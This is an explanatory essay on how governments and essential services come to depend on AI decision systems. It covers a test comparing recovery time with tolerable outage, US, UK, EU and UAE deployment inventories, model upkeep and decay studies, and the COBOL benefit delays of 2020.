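# How societies come to depend on AI decision systems, and what happens when those systems fail

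## What does it mean for a society to depend on an AI decision system?

Governments, banks and hospitals have processed cases by computer for decades. Since the early 2010s, more of that software has also taken over part of the judging, such as estimating which benefit claims look fraudulent, which visa applications are routine and which borrowers will repay. An *AI decision system* is software that has learned from data and makes or strongly shapes an institution's decisions. Critics of such systems have mostly written about bias, secrecy and wrongful refusals. A separate worry is that a society could come to need these systems so badly that it could not cope when they stop or go wrong. Assessing that worry requires care with the word "dependence", which in everyday speech covers anything from a habit to reliance on a life-support machine.

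### Learned systems and fixed rules

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the EU's AI Act covers software only if it infers how to produce its outputs. A database query that finds every customer who bought a product last month is not covered, because it follows instructions that a person wrote. The Act does cover a spam filter that learns patterns from emails people have labelled as spam or not spam, then applies those patterns to new emails.

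When the computer is down, a clerk can still apply a written rule on paper, such as one that refuses benefits to anyone with savings above a set limit. A learned system usually decides using a large set of numbers fitted to past cases. A clerk cannot work through those numbers by hand, and often nobody can put the rule they represent into words.

The Commission's category also includes older expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have written down. These are not AI decision systems as defined above, because they did not learn from data. They can still leave an office unable to work when they break, as can a payroll program. Learning from data adds a particular kind of failure.

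### Training, deployment and distribution shift

During training, engineers give the software past cases, often with the right answers attached, and adjust it until its own answers are good enough. The system is deployed when an institution starts using it on new cases. Some systems keep learning after that, but the Commission treats this as optional. A system that has stopped learning can spend years applying patterns from the time when its data was collected.

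*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is now used. Suppose a benefits system was trained on ten years of claims in which nearly everyone with an irregular income was self-employed. Then an epidemic closes the restaurants, and many waiters and cooks claim for the first time, with partial wages and unusual gaps in their records. The training data included very few people like them. The system will still return an answer, because it does so for any completed form, but its good record on earlier claims is weak evidence that the answer is right.

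Shift is not always harmful. A system that learned from one city's claims may work well in another. Ordinary changes can cause shift, such as when rents rise, employers change their contracts, or fraudsters learn what gets through. *Model decay* is the loss of accuracy over time in a system left unchanged while the world changes.

### When advice becomes a decision

Institutions often describe their software as advisory, with a human making the final decision. The European Commission considers a suggested job candidate a recommendation as long as people evaluate it, but says recommendations become decisions when they are "automatically applied". Cases where a person signs every decision but almost never rejects the software's recommendation fall in between and are hard to classify.

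The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), dealt with one of these. A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that "decision" in EU data protection law is broad enough to cover calculating the score itself. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it mattered to the court that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even if people took part in the process. The National Law Review adds that the score need not trigger the refusal automatically, as long as it makes the applicant ineligible in practice.

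The judgment concerns the rights of applicants and settles nothing about outages. Still, it suggests a usable test for "strongly shapes", which is to look at how often people depart from the output. Caseworkers who overturn one recommendation in three are plainly still deciding. If they overturn one in a thousand and have forty seconds for each file, they probably aren't. (A low rate alone proves little, since the system might be right nearly every time and the staff might be checking properly, so one would also want to know what the checking consists of.)

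The German court that referred the case pointed out that the lender could not have explained the score to the applicant, because the lender did not have the information. Such a lender also could not reproduce the score if the agency's service went down.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency pays housing and unemployment benefits. It received 100,000 claims a month before it bought an AI decision system, and it receives the same number now.

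| | Before the system | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received each month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Claims the system decides | 0 | 95,000 |
| Claims caseworkers decide | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Caseworkers | 1,000 | 50 |

Each caseworker decides 100 claims a month, then as now. Hiring and training replacements takes six months.

If the system stops, the 50 remaining caseworkers can still decide their 5,000 claims a month, but the other 95,000 join a queue. If the agency takes six months to recruit and train the 950 more people it needs, 570,000 claims will be waiting when they start. The full staff of 1,000 can only keep pace with new claims, so the queue won't shrink unless they work overtime. If each person decides 110 claims a month instead of 100, clearing the queue will take another 57 months.

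### The test for dependence

Two lengths of time determine whether this agency is dependent on its system. *Tolerable outage* is the longest time a society can go without a service before serious harm occurs. *Recovery time* is the time needed to restore the service by any means after its system fails. A society is *dependent* on a system when recovery time without that system is longer than the tolerable outage. Suppose most claimants can get by for one month on savings and borrowing before they start to lose their homes. The agency needs at least six months to restore the service without its software, so it is dependent.

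Emergency planners have long made a similar comparison. The 2010 edition of *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, asks each agency to set a "maximum tolerable downtime" for a process and a "recovery time objective" for the computers behind it. The objective must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because staff need time to work through the backlog from the outage. The benefits agency's queue is an extreme case of such a backlog. For systems behind the US government's essential functions, the tolerable downtime is 12 hours or less. The international standard ISO 22301, quoted in *Business Continuity Policy Appendix A* from Mid Sussex District Council in England, has a near equivalent, the time it would take for the adverse impacts to become "unacceptable".

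These planning terms differ from the definitions above in ways that can hide dependence. NIST's tolerable downtime is what the system's owner will accept, and an agency's managers may accept much more than a family facing eviction would. A recovery time objective is only a target, and an institution that has never tried to run without its system does not know how long recovery would actually take.

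An institution can use a system heavily without depending on it. A second agency might use the same software to decide the same 95% of claims, but move its 950 spare caseworkers to other departments and bring them back for one week every quarter to decide live claims. It could have them all back within two weeks, well inside the one month that claimants can bear. These caseworkers are the agency's *fallback*, another way to deliver the service when the system is unavailable or wrong. An agency without spare caseworkers could instead pay every claimant a flat provisional sum and correct the amounts later. Some people would receive money they should not have, but the agency would pass the test if the payments could start in three days.

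A society can depend on a system that decides only 2% of claims, if those claims are for emergency payments that have to go out within a day and nobody knows how to assess them without the system.

The definition asks whether an institution could restore the service "without the system", so a quick repair doesn't show that the institution was independent. If engineers repair the software by Wednesday, the service is back in two days and little harm follows, but the agency was still dependent because it had no other way to restore the service within the month. An institution can be dependent for years without incident, and the harm comes when the system fails and the repair is slow too.

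Britain's bank and insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has turned this kind of thinking into rules, and has met several complications that also apply to AI. Firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, a limit on disruption that always includes a length of time. If a firm judges that five days without a service would endanger the country's financial stability, it must set its limit within those five days. When setting the limit, the firm must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. This is a sensible rule for dependence in general, because a system's reliability doesn't affect how long an institution would take to cope without it. Firms must also stay within their limits when outside companies deliver part of the service.

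The supervisor acknowledges that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot confirm that the underlying data is reliable. This is a serious possibility with AI decision systems, because their failures can be harder to notice than a server crash. After a distribution shift, a system may keep deciding 95,000 claims a month, many of them wrongly, and the harm starts well before anyone at the agency decides to switch it off.

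Research on individual users has terms that are easy to confuse with the ones used here. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for single failures of judgement, such as accepting a wrong answer or delegating a task that the user should have kept, and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which people substitute the machine for their own judgement and learning. Both terms describe how people behave, and neither determines the result of the comparison of times. The benefits agency would be dependent even if its software had never made a mistake and its staff had never trusted it too much.

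### The argument in five premises

The claim that AI decision systems could put a whole society at risk is really a chain of claims. Set out in order, they are:

1. Institutions delegate decisions to AI systems and dismantle the alternative.
2. The systems need upkeep that few people can do.
3. The systems fail on unfamiliar situations.
4. People can no longer take over when that happens.
5. Many systems fail together, and recovery is slower than society can bear.

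*Upkeep* means the continuing work a system needs, such as monitoring, retraining, data repair and software updates. *Maintainers* are the people and firms who do this work or supply what it requires, including engineers, data suppliers, the model's developer and the hosting company. If there are few maintainers, the customer may end up in *supplier lock-in*, where switching costs so much that the customer stays with its current supplier despite worse terms.

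Any one of the five can be false while the other four are true. The agency might have dismantled nothing, keeping all 1,000 caseworkers on the payroll, and still find that after eight years of approving the system's output they cannot decide a claim unaided. This is *deskilling*, the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the work. Or the agency might have dismissed nearly all of them and find that they remember the job well enough to take over, but recovery is still slow, perhaps because the case records are stored inside the failed system. Upkeep could become easy, with thousands of competent engineers for hire, while the other four stay true. Or the software might handle unfamiliar claims very well but go down because its hosting company went bankrupt, in which case forty other agencies lose their systems too.

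The last premise contains the most assumptions. *Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than chance would produce. One source, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, is that several organisations in infrastructure, healthcare or public safety may buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. But if agencies use separately built systems, the failures might happen at different times, and the agencies might lend each other staff. Even a simultaneous failure is bearable if it lasts only an afternoon.

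An argument with this many premises is weaker than it sounds, even if each premise seems plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all of them are true is then about 33%. Some premises do make others more likely, though. For example, an institution that has dismantled its old procedures gives its staff no chance to practise them, which makes deskilling more likely. Even if the argument fails at its last step, 570,000 undecided claims at a single agency would be a disaster for the people waiting.

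### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) described this kind of dependence long before AI existed. In the story, people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Later, the authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects because hardly anyone wants to go. By then, the people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and nobody understands "the monster as a whole".

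The breakdown starts with small faults. The music develops a gasping sound and the bath water begins to stink. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises repairs, and after a while they stop noticing the faults. Then the beds fail to appear, everywhere at once, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus "was itself in need of repair". The people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. Soon afterwards the communication system fails worldwide without warning, and the people in the cities die.

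Forster's story contains most of the five premises, especially the one about upkeep. It leaves out failure on unfamiliar situations. The Machine decays and nobody can repair it, but it does not make bad decisions because the world has changed. Modern versions, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of cascading failures among automated systems, include this kind of failure. Forster also simplified by imagining a single Machine with no rival, whereas real institutions buy many systems from many firms. His story has survivors, the Homeless, who live in the mist and ferns on the surface, where everyone below believed life was impossible.

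## How far do governments and essential services already depend on AI?

The first premise is that institutions both delegate decisions to AI systems and dismantle their means of making those decisions without AI. Governments publish a fair amount about the delegation but very little about the dismantling.

### What governments count

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget completed in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, 447, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). NASA followed with 425, Veterans Affairs with 367, Energy with 340 and Justice with 314. Agencies classed 445 entries, including 215 from Veterans Affairs, as "high-impact", a label that brings extra duties such as testing and monitoring.

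It is hard to say how fast the number of AI uses reported by US federal agencies is growing. GovExec puts the rise over one year at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. The figures differ because they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses 1,757, while FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives 2,133, which matches the Brookings percentage. Changes in reporting also account for some of the rise. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changed reporting. Without NASA, the increase from the higher 2024 total is about 51%.

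Nearly 60% of the entries are pilots or projects still in preparation, and agencies have retired about 9%. Roughly a third are in operation, but many of these transcribe, summarise, answer phones or help programmers, so they are not AI decision systems in the sense used here. Even the high-impact list includes a VA call-centre bot and a tool for summarising clinical data.

The high-impact class also leaves out systems that may strongly shape decisions. Under President Biden, the equivalent class covered software that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to software that serves as the "principal basis" for one. Agencies then placed 110 uses in a new category for software they had presumed to be high-impact but decided was not. Brookings found that two agencies in the same department applied the rule in opposite ways. Immigration and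 Customs Enforcement excluded systems whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on systems it described in similar terms. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office has since advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the class. An agency whose staff merely approve the software's advice could claim the same exemption, much as SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions.

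Britain has no comparable total. The technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament in a written answer, *Government Departments* (2026), that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in use. The closest substitute is a public collection of "algorithmic transparency records", one for each tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 records in spring 2026. Coverage should improve because teams must now commit to publishing a record before they receive money for a tool the scheme covers.

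Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues (2026) used a database of more than 1,600 cases for *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations*. They warn that it contains historical data and may overstate older technologies. One entry is a French tax program that searches aerial photographs for blue rectangles and checks them against property records. It found over 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, worth about €10 million in extra tax. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, accounts for just over 200 cases. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's research service, describes its use in European administrations as "fragmented experimentation".

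These three numbers can't be compared. For example, an American agency may list a small research project that a British department would never have to record.

### What the deployed systems do

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a program called Automated Decision Support on benefit claims. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) credits it with helping to cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81. The backlog has fallen below 100,000 claims for the first time since 2020. The VA reports that it gets 94% of individual issues right but only 83% of whole claims. These figures are compatible, since a claim with three issues, each with an independent 94% chance of being right, has about an 83% chance of being entirely right. Both figures describe the department's output as a whole, so they do not show whether the errors come from the software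 or the staff.

If the program stopped tomorrow, the VA would presumably lose the 60 days it has gained. It would lose much more if it had since let go of the people who used to do the extra work, and average processing times can't show whether it has.

Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, receive 4 to 5 million claims a day and have roughly 500 fraud investigators, who would each have about three seconds per claim if they tried to read them all. Instead, about 250 models run daily to flag suspicious billing, and investigators, lawyers and the inspector general's office spend hours on the riskiest cases. No earlier team could have read every claim by hand, so the models have probably added checks more than they have replaced people. FedTech reports that this "fraud war room" saved nearly $2 billion in its first year. If the models stopped for a month, patients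 would still get treatment, but at that rate the programmes would lose up to about $165 million, or more if fraudsters noticed and sent in more false claims.

The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in 2025, including models that rank tax returns for audit. Without these models, auditors would have to select returns more crudely, and some people who owe tax would avoid paying it. Most tax would still be paid, because it does not depend on an audit. The IRS has also lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to congressional auditors cited by FedTech, so a broken model might take longer to fix.

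At American airports, facial recognition now does part of the identity check and has shortened the queues. Security officers still work beside the machines, and passengers may opt out, although Brookings notes that the option is hard to find. Each passenger who opts out gives the officers a little practice in working without the system, but this doesn't show what would happen to the queue if everyone needed a manual check on the same morning.

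Srinivas Mukkamala, who heads the security company Securin, reports that decision-support software in India's national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, contributed to 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025. AI-recommended diagnoses aided 12 million of them, about 4%. A doctor who loses the recommendation can still talk to the patient and make a diagnosis, so the small share matters less than whether doctors keep the habit of making their own diagnosis before reading the AI's.

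The airport opt-out is the closest any of these services comes to testing whether it can work without the software. FedTech's account of the VA, Medicare and the IRS mentions no such test, and the federal inventory has no question about one.

### Plans to run government with agents

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 the government said it would move 50% of its "sectors, services, and operations" to AI agents within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. An *AI agent* is software that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as checking a document, taking a payment and issuing a licence. The Cabinet approved a first list of services in May. In late November the government was still signing up companies to train 80,000 employees, and WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government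 launches partnerships* (2026) still described the 50% as a target.

Much less is in operation. The federal government started with four agents, Dubai Protocol reported, which cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Individual emirates have gone further. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi platform, TAMM, that renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically and "processes 95% of requests using AI". Software at the invented benefits agency decided the same percentage of claims, but TAMM's "using AI" could mean that software approves a request or merely that it sends the request to the right desk.

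Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on one system for matching payments, and another connects new customers. If all 16 stopped, people moving house might wait for power, but nothing in the announcement suggests that AI agents run the power stations or the water supply.

Omar Al Olama, the minister in charge of AI, explained the government's choice of 50% in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He said the government found that about 70% of services could tolerate some use of AI and that a mistake would be too risky in the other 30%. This ranks services by the harm a wrong decision would do, which can differ from the harm of getting no decision at all. For example, renewing a medical appointment is simple and hard to get badly wrong, but a patient may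 not be able to wait long for it. The "control tower" logs every action that a federal agent takes, which should help officials catch mistakes, but it can't provide the services itself when the agents are down.

How the government reaches the percentage may matter more for dependence than the percentage itself. The Emirati plan calls for redesigning policies and procedures around what AI can do. Tangi and colleagues find a similar idea in the EU's "AI-first" strategy, which holds that organisations must partly redesign their processes to suit AI if they want its full benefits. Software added to an old procedure can be removed, but after a redesign the old forms, job descriptions and office routines may no longer exist.

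### Who supplies the models and the computing

An institution may also have fewer alternative suppliers than it thinks. Mukkamala reports that the three largest cloud companies received about 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. He also cites Menlo Ventures' estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of businesses' use of large language models through direct software connections. Neither number is ideal evidence, because Mukkamala sells security services and Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic. The 88% also excludes models that agencies train on their own records, including many fraud detectors.

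The US inventory is closer to a primary source, and it looks much less concentrated. GovExec counted versions of Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries, under 3% of the total, and Anthropic's Claude in 25. But most entries give no details about the developer, and OMB lets agencies report common office uses of commercial AI in bulk. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies told OMB they had deployed at least one major chatbot, so reliance on a few model companies is probably higher than the entries suggest.

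Reliance on outside firms in general is easier to establish. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose origin is disclosed. The share is lower among projects still in development. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to make it work at scale.

### What an inventory cannot show

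OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every question that agencies may have to answer about an AI system. The questions cover the system's purpose, its supplier, its stage of development and the data behind it. For high-impact systems in full operation, they also cover testing, monitoring, staff training, appeals and whether there is an "appropriate fail-safe". None of them covers how many employees could still do the work, whether a manual procedure exists or how long the public could wait.

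The two hypothetical benefits agencies would therefore give the same answers, although only one could bring its caseworkers back in time. The fail-safe question would not distinguish them either. An agency could truthfully answer yes because it can switch the software off, which prevents wrong decisions but leaves claimants without any decision.

The number of reported uses is a poor guide to their importance. Some agencies listed a statistical programming language as a use of AI, occasionally several times. The Social Security Administration, which pays the country's public pensions, reported about 33 uses, fewer than a tenth of NASA's total. The inventory also omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB already requires, so asking agencies better questions might not improve the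 inventory.

The best evidence about the loss of alternatives to AI comes from officials who mention it in passing. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is one remark from one department, but it describes how a government can come to depend on AI without deciding to replace anyone with software. The government cuts staff to save money, the remaining employees rely on whatever tools they have, and eventually the tools do work that no employee has time to do.

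### Which services meet the test?

Many specialists think institutions could still manage without AI. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argues in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI usually speeds up an application and is seldom a core part of it. After a disaster, he would restore the ordinary critical services first. Most of the deployments above fit his description. The French tax office collected taxes before it used AI to find swimming pools in aerial images, and the VA was already deciding claims when they took 141 days.

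But software that begins as an accelerator can become harder to do without. The invented benefits agency could have switched its system off without much trouble in the first month, when all 1,000 caseworkers were still there. Yu himself says that organisations planning to rely deeply on AI have few ways to guarantee service when an outside model goes down, as several did for two or three hours in September 2026.

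On the published evidence, none of the services described here meets the test for dependence. Medicare's fraud detection comes close in one respect, since 500 investigators could not replace 250 models in any reasonable time, but the public could do without it for months. Airport officers can already check a face against a document, so an AI failure would be more likely to cause delays than closure. Dependence is harder to rule out for VA claims and for Abu Dhabi's licences and appointments. Many claimants can't go long without their money, and the answer depends on how many trained people remain, which neither government's AI figures include.

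Dependence in the strict sense is more likely in electricity grids. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) consider full automation suitable for balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, because people cannot react that fast. Their paper is conceptual and does not establish how many grids use software that learned from data for this task; fixed control rules can also act in milliseconds. Where a grid does rely on a learned system and that system fails, even experienced staff could not do the task in its place. The grid operator would need a second automatic system, preferably one trained on different data, that could take over before the power goes out.

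## What upkeep does an AI decision system need, and could AI do it?

An institution that buys an AI decision system also takes on the work of keeping it accurate. The argument's second premise is that few people can do this work. The premise would fail if the work were easy or if AI could do it.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an influential paper based on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn that machine learning systems that are quick to build often bring very large maintenance costs later. Those costs are easiest to see by following one full round of maintenance.

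### The upkeep cycle

The invented benefits agency's software learned from claims that caseworkers had decided up to a certain date. To update it, engineers need newer claims in the same form as the old ones. These can be hard to get, because part of each claim comes from records that other offices own. If the tax authority starts reporting income weekly instead of monthly, its staff may not think to tell the benefits agency.

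Each new claim also needs a correct answer, called a *label*. Some institutions get labels with almost no extra work. A hospital that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed finds out within a day or so whether it was right. A lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The benefits agency's problem is worse because its software decides 95,000 of the 100,000 monthly claims, and the only recorded answers for those claims are the software's own. If engineers trained the next version on these answers, it would learn to repeat the old version's mistakes. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, and suggest adding some randomness or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The agency could do this by having caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's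 answers. At 100 claims per person per month, a sample of 2,000 would occupy 20 of the 50 remaining caseworkers for a month, while their own cases waited. The agency therefore needs people who can judge claims, even if it never plans to go back to processing them by hand.

The next job is detecting model decay. A simple check is to compare the software's overall approval rate with caseworkers' approval rate on a similar sample of claims. If the software approves 80% and the caseworkers 65%, something has changed. The check is crude, because software that refused the wrong people at the right overall rate would pass it. Sculley and colleagues therefore advise breaking the figures down by group and setting limits on actions so that, for example, an unusual number of refusals in one day alerts a person.

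Retraining itself may be the easiest step. A hospital model described below takes about five minutes to retrain on four powerful processors. But *Temporal Generalization* (2025) calls frequent retraining of large general-purpose models economically impractical.

The agency must then retest the model, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still do worse on some claims, such as those from large families. It may also need to change its cut-offs. Suppose it sends every claim with a fraud score above 0.8 to an investigator. A retrained model may give that score to quite different claims, so someone has to choose a new cut-off. Doing all this by hand for dozens of models is slow and easy to get wrong.

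Most of the software around the model is ordinary code that fetches records, converts them, and passes results to the payment program. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" of this sort. Any of it can break when a connected program changes, even if the model still works correctly.

If an agency rents its model from a hosting company, the company may also retire the model on a date of its own choosing. The agency then has to rewrite its instructions for the replacement, reset the cut-offs and retest everything before the old model disappears. Even a more accurate replacement can cause errors. Suppose the old model regularly overstated rent arrears by 10% and the agency's engineers had corrected for it. A replacement that gets arrears right would make the payments wrong until someone removed the correction.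 Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of anything the system relies on until engineers have vetted the new version, but a customer can't do this with a model that exists only on the supplier's computers. An agency that holds its own copy can postpone the change, though its model gets older in the meantime.

### Why the costs stay hidden

Programmers use the term *technical debt*, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems have all the usual debt of ordinary software, plus extra kinds that are harder to find because they lie in the data and in the links between systems. Standard tools can list every part of a program that uses a given piece of code, but in 2015 few tools could do the same for a stream of data.

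One extra kind of upkeep comes from entangled inputs. If the benefits software has no reliable information on household size, it may give a lot of weight to rent during training, since larger households tend to pay more. If the agency then adds an accurate count of household members and retrains the software, rent gets less weight, and so perhaps do postcode and age, which had also partly stood in for household size. Decisions then change for claimants whose details have stayed the same. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Engineers can't correct one input and assume that the rest of the system will behave as before.

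Trouble also comes from people using the system's outputs without its engineers' knowledge. The agency's fraud scores might sit in a file that the housing department can read, and a housing official under pressure might start using them to decide which tenants to visit. If the benefits engineers then rescale the scores, the housing visits go to different people, and neither department can easily work out why.

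Inputs that contribute almost nothing can also do damage. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model makes errors because it still used them for some products.

Their paper draws on practice at one company and doesn't measure how much any of this costs. They acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric, and that a team that still works fast may be building up debt. Better tools can help find undeclared users and dead inputs. Entanglement is harder to fix because it results from the way these models combine their inputs. To judge a system's debt, they suggest asking, among other questions, how quickly a new team member can get up to speed, which is close to asking how much the institution depends on its current staff.

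### How fast do untouched systems decay?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the standard early measurement of how models lose accuracy over time. The researchers paired four common types of model with 32 sets of dated records, for 128 pairings. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of records, tested it on records from a later period, and divided the later error by the error at the start. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the pairings, even though the researchers chose only pairings that worked well at first and records with no abrupt changes.

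Some models gradually became less accurate, while others worked well for a year and then failed badly, although nothing obvious had changed in the data. On the same weather records, a neural network failed this way while a simple linear model stayed accurate for years. In a third group, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, which an engineer watching only the average would miss.

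The 91% figure comes from 32 sets of records and isn't the share of all AI systems that decay. Fifteen of the sets covered flight delays at American airports, 11 covered the prices of individual shares, and the rest covered four hospital clinics and the weather in Basel. None involved decisions about people's benefits or loans. The percentage also counts small declines along with large ones.

More recent studies give a better idea of how much retraining affects accuracy. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used data from 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. They ran a model that estimates how many of the day's emergency patients will need a bed through five years of past records, using different retraining schedules. They then measured how far its daily estimate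 was from the real number, which averaged about 38.

| Retraining schedule | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 3.7 |
| Every six months | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 5.9 |
| Never | 7.7 |

The model that was never retrained was off by 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and by 10.6 in 2024, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. Monthly retraining is inexpensive and prevented nearly all of this increase, but someone has to keep doing it.

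Retraining helped less at a second Perth hospital. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model built on records from 2016 and 2017. Its forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day over the next six years. Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. The retrained versions still got worse over time. One possible reason is that each retraining used all the earlier records, so the newest patients made up only a small part of the training data. Both studies replayed old records, and neither tested what happens when bed managers act on the forecasts.

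*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study from Hong Kong, seems to point the other way. It tested models on intensive care patients from 2018. A model trained on patients from 2008 scored 0.85, hardly worse than the 0.88 of one trained on patients from 2017. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5. So some systems can probably go ten years without retraining, at least for ranking patients. But good ranking may not be enough. In the Perth studies, the untouched model at the second hospital ranked patients about as well as ever while its bed estimates got much worse. An agency needs only the ranking to decide which claims to check first, but it also needs accurate estimates if it pays or refuses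 people according to a fixed cut-off.

Decay is faster where the subject changes quickly or where somebody is trying to beat the system. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums dropped from an AUROC of 0.76 to below 0.45 within a year, which is worse than tossing a coin. Retraining every three months kept it mostly between 0.65 and 0.70. *DRIFT* (2026) examined software that spots web addresses generated by malware, and found that models trained on 2023 data became unreliable after only a year or two. Fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) lost 24% to 30% of their score for finding fraud without false alarms over four successive periods. Retraining slowed the fall without stopping it. (Fraud also became rarer during the steepest drop, which makes it harder to find, so decay may not account for the whole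 loss.)

AI decision systems vary greatly in how much upkeep they need. Leaving a fraud detector alone for three years would be unsafe, but a model that predicts deaths in intensive care might stay useful for a decade. An institution can't tell which kind it has without testing the system on recent cases with known outcomes, so even a stable system needs someone to keep checking it.

### Skill that documents do not capture

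Upkeep depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, which *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes as practical and often undocumented understanding that people acquire by taking part in the work. A manual may therefore not be enough for one competent engineer to take over from another. At the benefits agency, one engineer might know that claims from a certain seaside town look fraudulent every October because all its hotels lay off their staff in the same week. She has never written this down because she has never had to explain it to anyone.

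The best evidence on what happens when such people are missing comes from older technology. In spring 2020, American states had to pay unemployment benefits to far more people than ever before, and new claims exceeded the previous weekly record of 695,000 in every remaining week of that year. Many states processed the claims with programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Every state had once used COBOL, and 22 had abandoned it by 2020.

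According to *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), states that ran their unemployment benefits on COBOL had a smaller share of very late payments than other states before the pandemic. But Congress then made the self-employed eligible and raised everyone's payments, and engineers had to change the programs in a hurry. Wisconsin's programs had about 8.6 million lines of code, including 50 years of additions. Some COBOL programmers came out of retirement, but there weren't enough of them. In June, Wisconsin was still working through claims from March, and its unit for rejected claims grew from 16 people to 140 that year.

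The age of the software even affected the law. Policymakers wanted to replace a higher share of each person's wages, but they knew the state systems would take too long to change, so they added a flat $600 a week instead. The typical recipient ended up with more than their old job had paid.

Navarrete estimates that card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere between mid-March and the end of 2020, which he translates into at least $40 billion of lost national output. Delayed benefits are a plausible mechanism. Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for delayed benefits cut their spending by about half the missing income.

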